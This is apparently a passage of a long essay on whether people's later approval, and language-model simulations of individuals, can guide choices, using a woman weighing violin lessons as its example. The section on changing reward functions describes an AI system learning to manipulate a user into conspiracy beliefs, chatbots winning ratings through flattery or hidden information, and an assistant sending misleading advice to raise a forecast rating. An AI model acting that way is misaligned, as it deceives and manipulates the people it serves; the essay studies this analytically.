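2. That preference will be reasonable, and she will be in no worse position then to know the facts or to evaluate them.
3. If a person can reasonably predict such a preference, she should already have it.
4. So Ruth should now prefer to take the lessons.
5. So she should take them.

The second premise rules out some easy counterexamples. Harman imagines a drug that leads someone to make terrible choices and feel delighted with them, and an expedition on which misleading evidence convinces the explorer that she has made an important discovery. Both people would be glad they did it, but that is no reason to take the drug or join the expedition.

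Harman rejects the third premise. What it is reasonable for someone to prefer can change, because who they love can change. The premise sounds plausible because a similar principle seems to hold for beliefs. If Ruth knew that tomorrow, with more evidence, she would be almost sure of something, she would have good reason to be almost sure today. But beliefs differ from preferences here, because a belief should be true whenever a person holds it, and the truth doesn't change overnight.

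Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. The girl can predict that she would love the child and wouldn't wish him away, even if she came to think that her life would have gone much better had she waited. Harman considers that later preference entirely reasonable. But the girl can't love a child who doesn't exist yet, so she doesn't now have that love as a reason to have him, and she should wait. Harman makes a similar argument about parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. That case is more disputed because she assumes that it is worse to be deaf.

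People also become attached to who they are. In another of Harman's cases, someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She knows the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would then value those traits. Harman says this doesn't show that she should enlist. Similarly, after five years of lessons, Ruth may be unable to identify with a Ruth who never played.

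Harman still accepts some reasoning of this kind. She stays home to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and she thinks this reasoning is good. Working is the better option, which is why she should do it and why she will be glad. Later gladness is therefore evidence for a choice, unless it comes from something like a new attachment.

Ruth has both kinds of reason for endorsing the visits. Her friend had almost no other visitors, which was already a reason to visit before the two of them grew closer. The visits created the other reason, their present closeness. If Ruth endorses the visits mainly because of that closeness, she may report accurately what she stands by, but her endorsement is weak evidence that she chose well.

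### Two Ruths and two paths

Suppose a researcher could interview two versions of Ruth five years from now, one who took the lessons and one who never did. After careful reflection, each rates both paths from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Having studied the violin | Not having studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth who studied | 8 | 4 |
| Ruth who never studied | 3 | 7 |

The Ruth who studied music can hardly imagine her life without it. The other Ruth spent those evenings with her children and thinks five years of scales would have been a waste. Neither is mistaken about the facts, and each prefers her own path by four points.

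Ruth will therefore endorse whichever path she takes. A simulation could correctly predict this without any information about her. The prediction also wouldn't help her decide, because it supports both options equally.

Harman argues that a person who would be glad either way can still choose wrongly. The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, but she should still wait. Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help much more. Harman's example is Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, but she would be more intensely glad to have had the child than to have been prudent, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

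A useful forecast has to specify which version of a person is judging and what she is comparing. For example, it could predict that after five years of lessons, Ruth will rate having studied four points above not having studied. A second forecast should predict how she would rate the same two options if she had never studied. A researcher will be able to check only one of these forecasts, because Ruth will either study or not.

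Ruth learns more from the pair of forecasts if the two judges agree. Suppose the Ruth who never studied would rate studying 7 and not studying 5. Ruth would then be glad if she took the lessons and sorry if she didn't, which looks like a good reason to take them. Harman gives no counterexample to that inference, but she leaves open whether it always holds. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of the wrong choice, and perhaps some experiences create an aversion that makes it reasonable to regret the right one.

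### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that reasoning from later gladness compares the wrong numbers. It compares the 8 that Ruth the violinist gives her own life with the 4 she gives a life she isn't living. Pettigrew would compare the 8 with the other Ruth's 7, so that each self rates the life she actually gets.

He defends this with an example about two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less. You can take the first pill and eat lemon sorbet, or take the second and eat dark chocolate ice cream. If you take the first, you will wish you were eating the ice cream, and if you take the second, you will be glad you aren't eating the sorbet. You should still obviously take the first pill, because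 you will love what you eat.

On this comparison, the violin wins 8 to 7, but only if both Ruths use the scale the same way. If the Ruth who never studied rates everything two points lower than the violinist would, her 7 is equivalent to the violinist's 9, and not studying wins. Each Ruth still prefers her own path by four points. The shift affects only the comparison between the two Ruths, which is the one Pettigrew needs.

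He also gives the present self a say. Pettigrew, who had long been trying to decide whether to adopt a child, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. Past, present and future selves each receive a weight, and the weights add up to one. If we leave out Ruth's past selves and any uncertainty, the value of a path is

U(path) = α₁ × u₁(path) + α₂ × u₂(path)

where u₁ is her rating today, u₂ is the rating given by the self whom that path would produce, and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. Suppose Ruth today rates studying 5 and not studying 6. With equal weights, both paths score 6.5. If she gives more weight to her present self, she should skip the lessons, and if she gives more weight to her future selves, she should take them.

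Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. Studying would raise Ruth's rating of studying by three points, whereas not studying would raise her rating of not studying by only one. If she therefore lowered her violinist self's weight to 0.4 and raised her present self's to 0.6 for studying, but kept the weights equal for not studying, studying would score 6.2 and not studying 6.5.

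The main objection is that almost everything depends on the weights. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that his theory requires only that a rational person's weights add up to one. His further advice about closeness can lead to odd results. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once retired he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew sides with the present Fernando, partly because that self is closer.

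Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same advice, she should commit to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Burri acknowledges that Pettigrew could let her give extra weight to better values, but Fernanda would have to decide for herself which values those are.

A forecast can list what each self would say, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose weights. Ruth needs weights only when she decides what to do with the forecast.

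### What a beginner can't yet know

Pettigrew's method assumes that Ruth can fill in the violinist's ratings before she has ever played. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing some choices can't do this. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her values. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

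Learning the violin might do both more slowly. Ruth doesn't know what it is like to play in a quartet, or how much she would care about it once she could. If Paul is right, she can't choose by working out which future would be better for her, because she can't tell how good one of them would be. Paul suggests that such choices can depend on whether a person wants to discover what the new life is like.

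The usual reply is that Ruth can treat the violinist's rating as one more thing she is unsure about. She could talk to people who took up an instrument at her age and conclude that she has a 60 percent chance of rating the course 8 and a 40 percent chance of rating it 3, which gives an expected rating of 6. Paul answers that someone who decides an intimate matter from statistics about other people isn't really choosing from her own point of view.

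That answer may trouble Ruth, but it matters less to a forecaster, who only has to be accurate. The forecaster's more practical problem is that adults still playing after five years are mostly the ones who liked it, so a forecast based on their experience will be too optimistic.

Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, doubts that people change in a single leap. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, describes Callard's account of becoming a parent. People imagine and fantasize about parenthood, try to learn about it, and watch other people's children. On this account, deciding to become a parent is only one step in a longer change.

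Callard calls this "aspiration", the work of acquiring a value that one can only partly grasp at the start. Ruth may practice Bach because she suspects there is something in the music she can't hear yet. In Callard's terms, her reason is "proleptic" because part of it, such as the prospect of playing for her family, already appeals to her, and part is a value she expects to understand only later.

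Ruth took lessons to become a better judge of music, and she did. If Callard is right, that is a better reason to trust the violinist's 8 than the fact that the violinist will be glad. But a trained ear makes her a better judge of how well she plays, not of whether playing was worth the evenings away from her children. The Ruth who never studied may judge that just as well.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review essay on Callard's book, objects that the learners she describes have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Many beginners like the sound of the violin, and that would explain why they practice. The Point reports a different criticism from the philosopher Kate Manne, who thinks Callard champions aspiration without accounting for the pernicious things that go by that name. Someone might work for years to acquire a cult's values and end up certain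 that she now sees more clearly, but that work wouldn't make her a reliable judge of the result.

### When somebody else can change the judge

Ruth chose the lessons that changed her. Later approval is even less trustworthy when someone else steered the change. Pettigrew discusses this problem in a later paper on nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person it influenced approves of it. But if the nudge changed that person's values, they may approve only for that reason, a problem that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019.

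Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyze a similar problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Researchers often model such a system as taking a series of actions, where each action a moves the world from a state s to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the standard model, the reward function never changes.

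Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same step can therefore be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another. A designer has to decide whose reward function will score each step.

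In their main example, an AI system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The unconverted Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the believer scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more conspiracy theories at 100. Suppose Bob begins unconverted and the system does the same thing three times. The totals depend on which Bob keeps score:

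| Whose reward function scores each step | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |

With real-time reward, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the next two, so converting Bob yields a positive total reward by the third step. With final reward, the total is positive after one step, because Bob, now a believer, looks back on his conversion and scores it at 100. His earlier wishes don't affect the score. Training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so the system can learn to manipulate people without intending to.

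The appealing rationale for final reward is that people's judgments generally improve over time, so the last one is the best. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Relying on the initial judge creates other problems. If Bob were already a believer when the system first learned his preferences, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would score every step at −10.

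They compare eight possible objectives in all and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. One of the others uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, so it can't help anyone improve on those preferences. Another treats one cognitive state as the correct one, which requires someone to choose that state.

Their most cautious proposal allows a system to influence someone only if every version of the person it could produce would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system chooses one that no other beats in every version's judgment. The version of Ruth who never studied prefers not studying by 7 to 3, so an AI assistant that followed this rule could never encourage her to take lessons. The same rule protects Bob, but it would also forbid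 much of what good teachers do.

We can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is scrolling on her couch, tired, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob. If an assistant reminds Ruth to practice on an evening when she would rather not, its influence might be good or bad.

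It may help to know whether the person wanted to change. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, and knows that spending time with a friend would have that effect. Ruth might likewise want to become someone who enjoys practicing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent preferences about one's own preferences.

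Kanwal and Tran's later formula also relies on the person's final preferences, but its pass mark reduces a system's incentive to change them. A system that already passes gains nothing by making Ruth more contented, so only a system below the mark needs the separate limit on shifting her preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and assume that the system knows every reward function. They admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. Their results prove that these incentives can arise but don't measure how strongly they affect the systems people use.

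A simulation that only forecasts Ruth's verdict has no such incentive. The incentive appears when another system tries to maximize the forecast rating. Suppose an AI assistant tests messages on a simulation of Ruth and sends the real Ruth the one that leads to the highest simulated rating after five years. If good advice on practicing leads to an 8 and telling her that playing in tune doesn't matter leads to a 9, the assistant will tell her it doesn't matter.

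## How well language models now simulate particular people

An AI assistant that chooses its messages by how a simulated Ruth rates them relies on the simulation resembling the real Ruth. Most of the evidence on how well simulations resemble people comes from questions that participants could answer on the spot, which are easier than hers.

### Predicting answers to a survey

The best-known results come from Park and colleagues, whose figures have changed since the first version of their paper. In 2024 they reported that simulations predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. The current version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It reports how often a simulation chose the same answer as the participant on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and living conditions in the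 United States.

| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85 percent from 2024 is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the participants, would score 75 percent on the same measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5 a simulation closes. Simulations given demographic details close about a twentieth of it, while those given both the interview and the survey close two-thirds.

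Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about anybody. Simulations built from demographic details agreed with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent of the time. Simulations built from the interview and survey agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the real person 73 percent of the time, so they resembled the individual more than they resembled people in general.

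The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Half an hour with Ruth might therefore be enough, but only if the conversation covered the relevant topics. A short interview could easily miss music altogether, whereas random deletion leaves a little of every topic.

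The correlation between predicted and actual scores on the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits such as extraversion, also rose, from 0.73 with demographic details to 0.86 with the interview and survey. When participants took the test twice, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

The interview and survey did not make choices involving real money more predictable. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations built from demographic details were off by 0.27 on average, and those with the interview and survey were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have been off by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

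Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they behave when something is at stake. If so, a simulation may be better at forecasting what Ruth would say about practicing than whether she would practice.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the analysis afterwards.

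### Simulations that never waver

Participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, while the simulations hardly changed theirs. Park and colleagues don't need to report the simulations' consistency directly for a reader to estimate it. For questions with ordered options, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64 as measured and 0.74 after correction for inconsistency on both sides. The standard correction is

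r_corrected = r_measured / √(r_people × r_simulation)

where r_people is the correlation between the participants' two sets of answers (0.76) and r_simulation is the correlation between two runs of the simulation. Solving for r_simulation gives about 0.98. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures that summarize many questions, but the yes/no questions give nearly the same result. The comparison also favors the simulations, because the participants had lived through two weeks and a second run starts from the same information.

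A simulation of a person can give consistent answers that are inaccurate. If a simulation of Ruth gives the same answer a hundred times, the last 99 replies add almost no evidence about her.

A simulation's consistency can also raise its accuracy score. Suppose that when Ruth is asked whether she is glad she took up the violin, she says yes 80 percent of the time and no otherwise, depending on her mood. If her answers on different days are independent, two of them will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always says yes will match her answers 80 percent of the time, more often than they match each other, but it will give no sign that she has doubts.

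A simulation that wavered exactly as Ruth does would match her only 68 percent of the time. People's consistency is therefore a useful benchmark, but a simulation can score above it, and the one with the best score may imitate an undecided person poorly.

This matters most for considered verdicts. When Ruth reviewed her three processes twice, she put the violin second on one occasion and the easy friendship second on the other. A simulation that put the violin second both times would make her seem more settled than she is. One way to avoid this is to ask the simulation for probabilities, as Park and colleagues did for 200 participants. For Ruth, a forecast that gave each order a 50 percent chance would be better than one that confidently repeated either order.

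### High accuracy with low correlation

The results of another large test look less favorable. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on a panel of people in the United States and on their digital twins. Each twin had its person's answers to 500 questions about background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article and the likelihood of applying for a job.

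On average, the twins' accuracy was 75 percent, but the correlation between their answers and people's was only 0.20. Accuracy here is 100 percent minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale's range, whereas Park and colleagues use the share of exact matches. Correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

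The two measures can disagree, as these invented ratings by four violin learners show. They rate their course from 0 to 10.

| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | | |
| Simulation A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 95% | 0 |
| Simulation B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 80% | 1 |

Simulation A predicts a 7 for everyone. Its predictions are always close, but they don't show who liked the course more. Its correlation is undefined, though researchers in this field count it as zero. Simulation B's predictions are two points too low for everyone, but they rank the learners perfectly.

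Real answers often cluster in this way, so a generic guess is usually close. In the 19 studies, answers drawn at random from the scale were 63 percent accurate, and twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as the full twins. The additional detail did improve the correlation. For one outcome that Peng and colleagues single out, it raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent.

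A correlation of 0.20 is weak. If both sets of answers follow a normal distribution, the answers of two randomly chosen people's twins will be in the same order as the people's own answers about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the method needs no real answers to the question itself, and Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning program would need to train on about 180 people's answers to do as well.

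The higher correlation of 0.64 from Park and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because they used a newer model and their statistic estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind people's coarse answers, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. Their questions also covered familiar matters such as religion and work, whereas many participants in the 19 studies were reacting to something new. Ruth has never played an instrument, so a forecast about the violin is more like predicting those reactions.

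### Telling people apart and predicting change

All of these scores depend on how well a simulation matches people's answers at one time. Ruth wants to know how her own experience will change, and a simulation can tell people apart very well without predicting that. Here are the yearly averages for Ruth and two other invented learners, on the scale from −5 to +5, with the output of a simulation that gives each learner the same rating for both years.

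| Learner | Real rating, year 1 | Real rating, year 5 | Simulated rating, years 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Second learner | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Third learner | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The correlation between real and simulated ratings is 1 in both years. But the three learners' enjoyment rose by 5, 3.5 and 2 points, and the simulation predicted no change for any of them, so anyone who relied on it would advise Ruth against the violin.

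Predicting later data from earlier data is closer to what she needs, but a model can do fairly well at this by predicting no change. In the British survey that Prati and Senik analyzed, 46 percent of people gave the same life-satisfaction rating as the year before, so a program that copied last year's rating would be right almost half the time. To find out whether a model predicts change, researchers have to test whether it beats such a program, or score the predicted change itself.

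### What data collected over years have shown

Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly could support these tests, but researchers often use them for other purposes. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed residents of Germany since 1984. They used a snapshot of the 2023 round, gave the models up to 766 answers per person and held back 183 others.

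Their best accuracy was 78.8 percent and their best correlation was 0.59, which would put two people in the right order about 70 percent of the time. As in the 19 studies, more information about a person improved the correlation much more than the accuracy. The strong results may partly reflect which questions were held back. More than 40 percent were about work, housing or income, where one fact often narrows down another, and only about 4 percent were about attitudes, values or personality.

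Kinzinger and Hartmann used answers from a single point in time, so they tested differences between people. The panel would also allow a much harder test: predicting a person's 2023 answers from their 2013 answers.

Life satisfaction is closer to Ruth's question than employment is. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from details such as income, health and employment. On a ten-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression was fitted to other respondents' answers, which the models had not seen, and all four models are now old. Still, the difference is not trivial, since a shift of 0.4 points is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

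The models made their largest errors for the least satisfied people. All four gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three gave too much weight to education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to models following associations in language, where education is associated with success. To test this, they gave models made-up findings about life satisfaction, and most models extended the findings to other conditions described in similar words. People also write admiringly about learning an instrument, so a simulation might overrate Ruth's lessons. This study, too, compared different people, each of whom had answered once.

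A study called COVID-Dynamic questioned adults in the United States in 16 rounds between April 2020 and January 2021, a period in which many people's feelings presumably changed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave each digital twin a person's background and some of their answers from one round, then asked it for other answers from the same round. In the tenth round, accuracy was mostly between 75 and 80 percent. Because each score compares twins with people within a single round, the scores test how people differ without measuring how anyone changed between rounds.

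Zhang and Ma also varied what the prompt said about the date and the pandemic. Some versions gave the correct date or described the state of the pandemic, some gave no date, and others described a fictional pandemic with a date in the past or future. These changes barely affected most models' answers, even though the models usually recognized the date when asked about it. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 4, for example, stayed between 78.4 and 78.8 percent.

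Zhang and Ma conclude that the twins are not very sensitive to time. Another possible explanation is that a person's other answers from August 2020 already reflected the pandemic, so the date added little information. Under either explanation, the result gives no reason to think that writing "five years have passed" in a prompt would make a simulation answer as Ruth would after living through those years.

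*LifeSentence* uses earlier data to predict later events, much as Ziems and colleagues tried to predict survey answers from 2019. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the recorded lives of about 52,000 members of the German panel and tested it on some 13,000 others. They gave the model a person's history up to a random point, including jobs, schooling, marriages, births and illnesses, and had it predict the next event.

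| | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Best conventional program | 58.2% | 15.0% |

Most of the improvement was therefore in timing. The model could also generate the rest of a person's record, an average of 23 years. About 63 percent of the event types that appeared in either the real or the generated record appeared in both.

These are real forecasts over years, but they concern what happens to people, not how people value it. The 20 types of event include no friendships or hobbies. The history given to the model includes earlier ratings of life satisfaction, but the model predicts such ratings only in a different task. There it receives a person's events and infers the yearly ratings that accompanied them. Liu and colleagues found that the inferred ratings fell after a medical diagnosis, much as real ones do. This is a pattern across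 a group, and the model's input already included the diagnosis, so it is not evidence that anyone could have forecast a particular person's satisfaction.

Liu and colleagues add that their model produces a single future without a reliable estimate of its uncertainty, and that this needs fixing before anyone applies the model to individuals. A forecaster would want to tell Ruth how likely she is to quit in the second year, which can't be estimated from one generated life.

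### What the criteria measure

The table sets out the human records behind these results and what a model had to do to match them.

| Test | Criterion | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, personality scores and choices in games | Match people at one time |
| Peng and colleagues | Ratings, judgments and intentions in 19 studies | Match people at one time |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Survey answers from one round | Match people at one time |
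| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | One rating of life satisfaction | Match people at one time |
| Zhang and Ma | Answers within each of 16 rounds | Match people at one time, repeatedly |
| Liu and colleagues | Dated life events | Predict a later date from earlier data |
| Liu and colleagues | Yearly ratings of life satisfaction | Recover ratings from recorded events |

Most of the criteria are single answers in which people sum up an attitude, a trait or their whole life. Life satisfaction comes closest to Ruth's question, but it is a judgment of her whole life, so it can't stand in for any of the three values of the violin course. She would also answer a life satisfaction question in seconds, without looking at a diary or considering what else she might have done.

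None of these scores comes from experience sampling. The closest data come from the 19 studies, where participants reacted to an article they had just read. Those reactions don't measure how an hour of the participants' own lives felt. Checking a forecast of how practice will feel would require ratings from many hours of practice.

Considered verdicts are missing too. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks, which is one step of the procedure for finding out what Ruth stands by. But they did this to measure consistency, without first taking people through records, reasons and alternatives. A participant who gave the same answer twice may have thought it over carefully or just repeated a habitual opinion, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

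## Whether language-model simulations reproduce retrospective biases

To forecast Ruth's remembered value, a simulation has to reproduce the errors she will make in recalling her past. If she remembers the violin more warmly than she rated it at the time, the average of those ratings will underestimate her answer.

### Reciting, imitating and simulating

The peak-end rule is in textbooks and popular articles, so a language model could produce a believable remembered rating for Ruth just by applying it. It could also imitate how people write about the past. Adults who have learned an instrument often write that the first year was torture and that it was all worth it, and a model can write the same in Ruth's voice without knowing anything about her lessons.

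Simulating remembered value instead means turning a record of moments into a rating that depends on the same features of the record as people's ratings do, and about as strongly.

A model that recites or imitates can give the right answer by luck. But a model that recites the strict peak-end rule would predict that Ruth remembers the violin far more fondly than the easy friendship, whereas the milder rule predicts almost equal fondness for the two. A model that imitates might still write that it was all worth it if her fifth year had averaged −2 instead of 4.

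### Felt duration in written scenes

One experiment gives some idea of how far models recite. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) asked people and models which of two equally long events felt longer to a character. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either busy with household tasks or lying on the floor watching the ceiling fan spin. Earlier research suggests that over long periods, empty time feels longer than busy time. In pairs of this kind, people chose the empty period 70 percent of the time, and models chose it 84 percent of the time.

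The study covered five such illusions. For each one, participants and models judged how long the event felt to the character and how long the passage felt to the reader, which makes ten comparisons. The 60 human participants showed a reliable effect in seven. The 14 models tended in the same direction in all seven, but overall they chose the answer predicted by the research 17 percentage points more often than people did.

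The models could exaggerate these effects without misunderstanding people. If 70 percent of people think the evening with the ceiling fan felt longer, that evening is the best guess about any one stranger, and a model that always gave its best guess would choose it every time. Bao and Srikumar mention this possibility, and add that random noise in people's answers may have weakened the human effects. A simulation of Ruth has to do more than guess what most people would say, because she may be one of the other 30 percent.

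Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them, Qwen3-32B, appealed to psychological research or a named theory in 38.6 percent of its written reasoning, without being asked for an explanation. This looks like reciting, but the model chose the predicted answer about as often when it cited research (80.7 percent) as when it didn't (81.7 percent). The comparison is weak evidence for or against reciting, since written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and a model can use a finding without naming it.

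Bao and Srikumar also removed words that gave away what each scene was meant to show. Most of the effects remained, so the models weren't just matching words. However, the preference for the empty evening weakened toward chance.

Felt duration also differs from remembered value, since people can notice that an episode was longer without letting its length affect their rating. A model could therefore reproduce all these illusions and still count duration when it rates an episode.

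### Models that forget too little

Ruth will have forgotten most of her lessons by the time anyone asks about them, while a model with her diary in its prompt has access to every page. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tasks. In one task, participants saw a list of digits and had to repeat it. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled 20.

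Instructing the models to act like a human participant made no difference on that task, and reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few. When the task was to retell a short story, the same reminder made most models respond more like people. That is encouraging if you want a simulation to talk about the violin years as Ruth would, although retelling a story doesn't require judging how good it was.

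The researchers got better results with a stricter method, in which a model read the material, saved notes in only four slots, and answered from the notes alone. Its scores became much more like people's, especially on short-term memory tasks, but its mistakes did not. On the digit task, it often cut the list short, which people rarely did. Models that had only been reminded about human memory typically gave a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87 percent had the right length, compared with 55 percent of people's.

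Five people's results on the digit task improved GPT-5.4's imitation of human forgetting on that task, but results from a word-recognition task did not. So a simulation given examples of how Ruth forgets appointments may not reproduce how she forgets music lessons.

Even a realistic memory limit might not produce the peak-end rule. Suppose a model has four slots for notes on Ruth's course. If it saves the first lesson, the week she nearly quit, her first duet and the final recital, its rating will depend on those moments. It could instead save a summary such as "dull at first, better every year", which is closer to an average. People may keep both, as Mason and colleagues' experiment suggested. None of the ten memory tasks asked for an overall rating, so we can't tell from them which kind of note leads to a rating like a person's.

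Another approach, *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026), gives simulated people an invented past. It starts from a short description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York, and uses language models to write the life that led there. The system first infers which milestones must have happened for the description to be true, then writes summaries of life periods and recurring events, along with detailed scenes of the moments that shaped the person. In conversation, it retrieves the memories most relevant to the situation.

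This resembles Ross's theory, in which people reconstruct their past from how things are now. But the people Ross described had a real past that a researcher could compare with their memories. MemoryForge starts from only the description, so there is no record that its memories could distort.

With GPT-5.4 mini, agents that had these memories scored 4.61 on a five-point role-play benchmark, compared with 4.35 for the best alternative, which shows that they play a character more convincingly. If the system wrote a violin course for Ruth, it would be imitating the memories of someone like her, and the result would be weak evidence of how she rates her own memories.

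### Recency for a different reason

A model might also appear to follow the peak-end rule because it gives too much weight to what it read last. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and saw both options' outcomes after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points per choice.

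People took the risky option 71 percent of the time, and the models took it between 74 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. On that measure, both seem to give rare losses too little weight. But right after a loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. The loss affected people least three rounds later, and then they grew warier again, as if they suspected another was due.

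Across four tasks, a rule of choosing whichever option had the best outcome in the last round matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices, depending on the setup, and 67 percent of people's. When every prompt included the entire history, the rule still matched 82 percent of GPT-4o mini's choices and 84 percent of Gemini's.

If a simulation of Ruth worked like this, its rating of the violin course would depend on how the final recital went, and it would appear to reproduce an end effect. A researcher could test this by listing her years in reverse order, with their dates. If the rating then depended on her first year, now listed last, the model was responding to position in the text.

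The experiment concerns choices, and nobody asked the models to imitate a person. Both models are also old, so their strong recency effect may not be typical of current models. The experiment still shows that a model can match people's average behavior for a reason that would make it fail in other situations.

### Whether better models make human mistakes

A more capable model could be worse at reproducing errors. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave questions from psychology experiments to older and newer models from four developers. Some questions concern preferences. For example, most people who have been given $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to an even chance of another $1,000, but most people who have been given $2,000 prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to losing $500 for certain. The final amounts are the same in both cases, so under expected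 utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, a person who prefers the certain option in one case should prefer it in the other. Other questions concern beliefs, such as judgments of probability, and have a correct answer.

As models improved, they answered the preference questions more like people and the belief questions more correctly. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, while the later Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten belief questions right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right.

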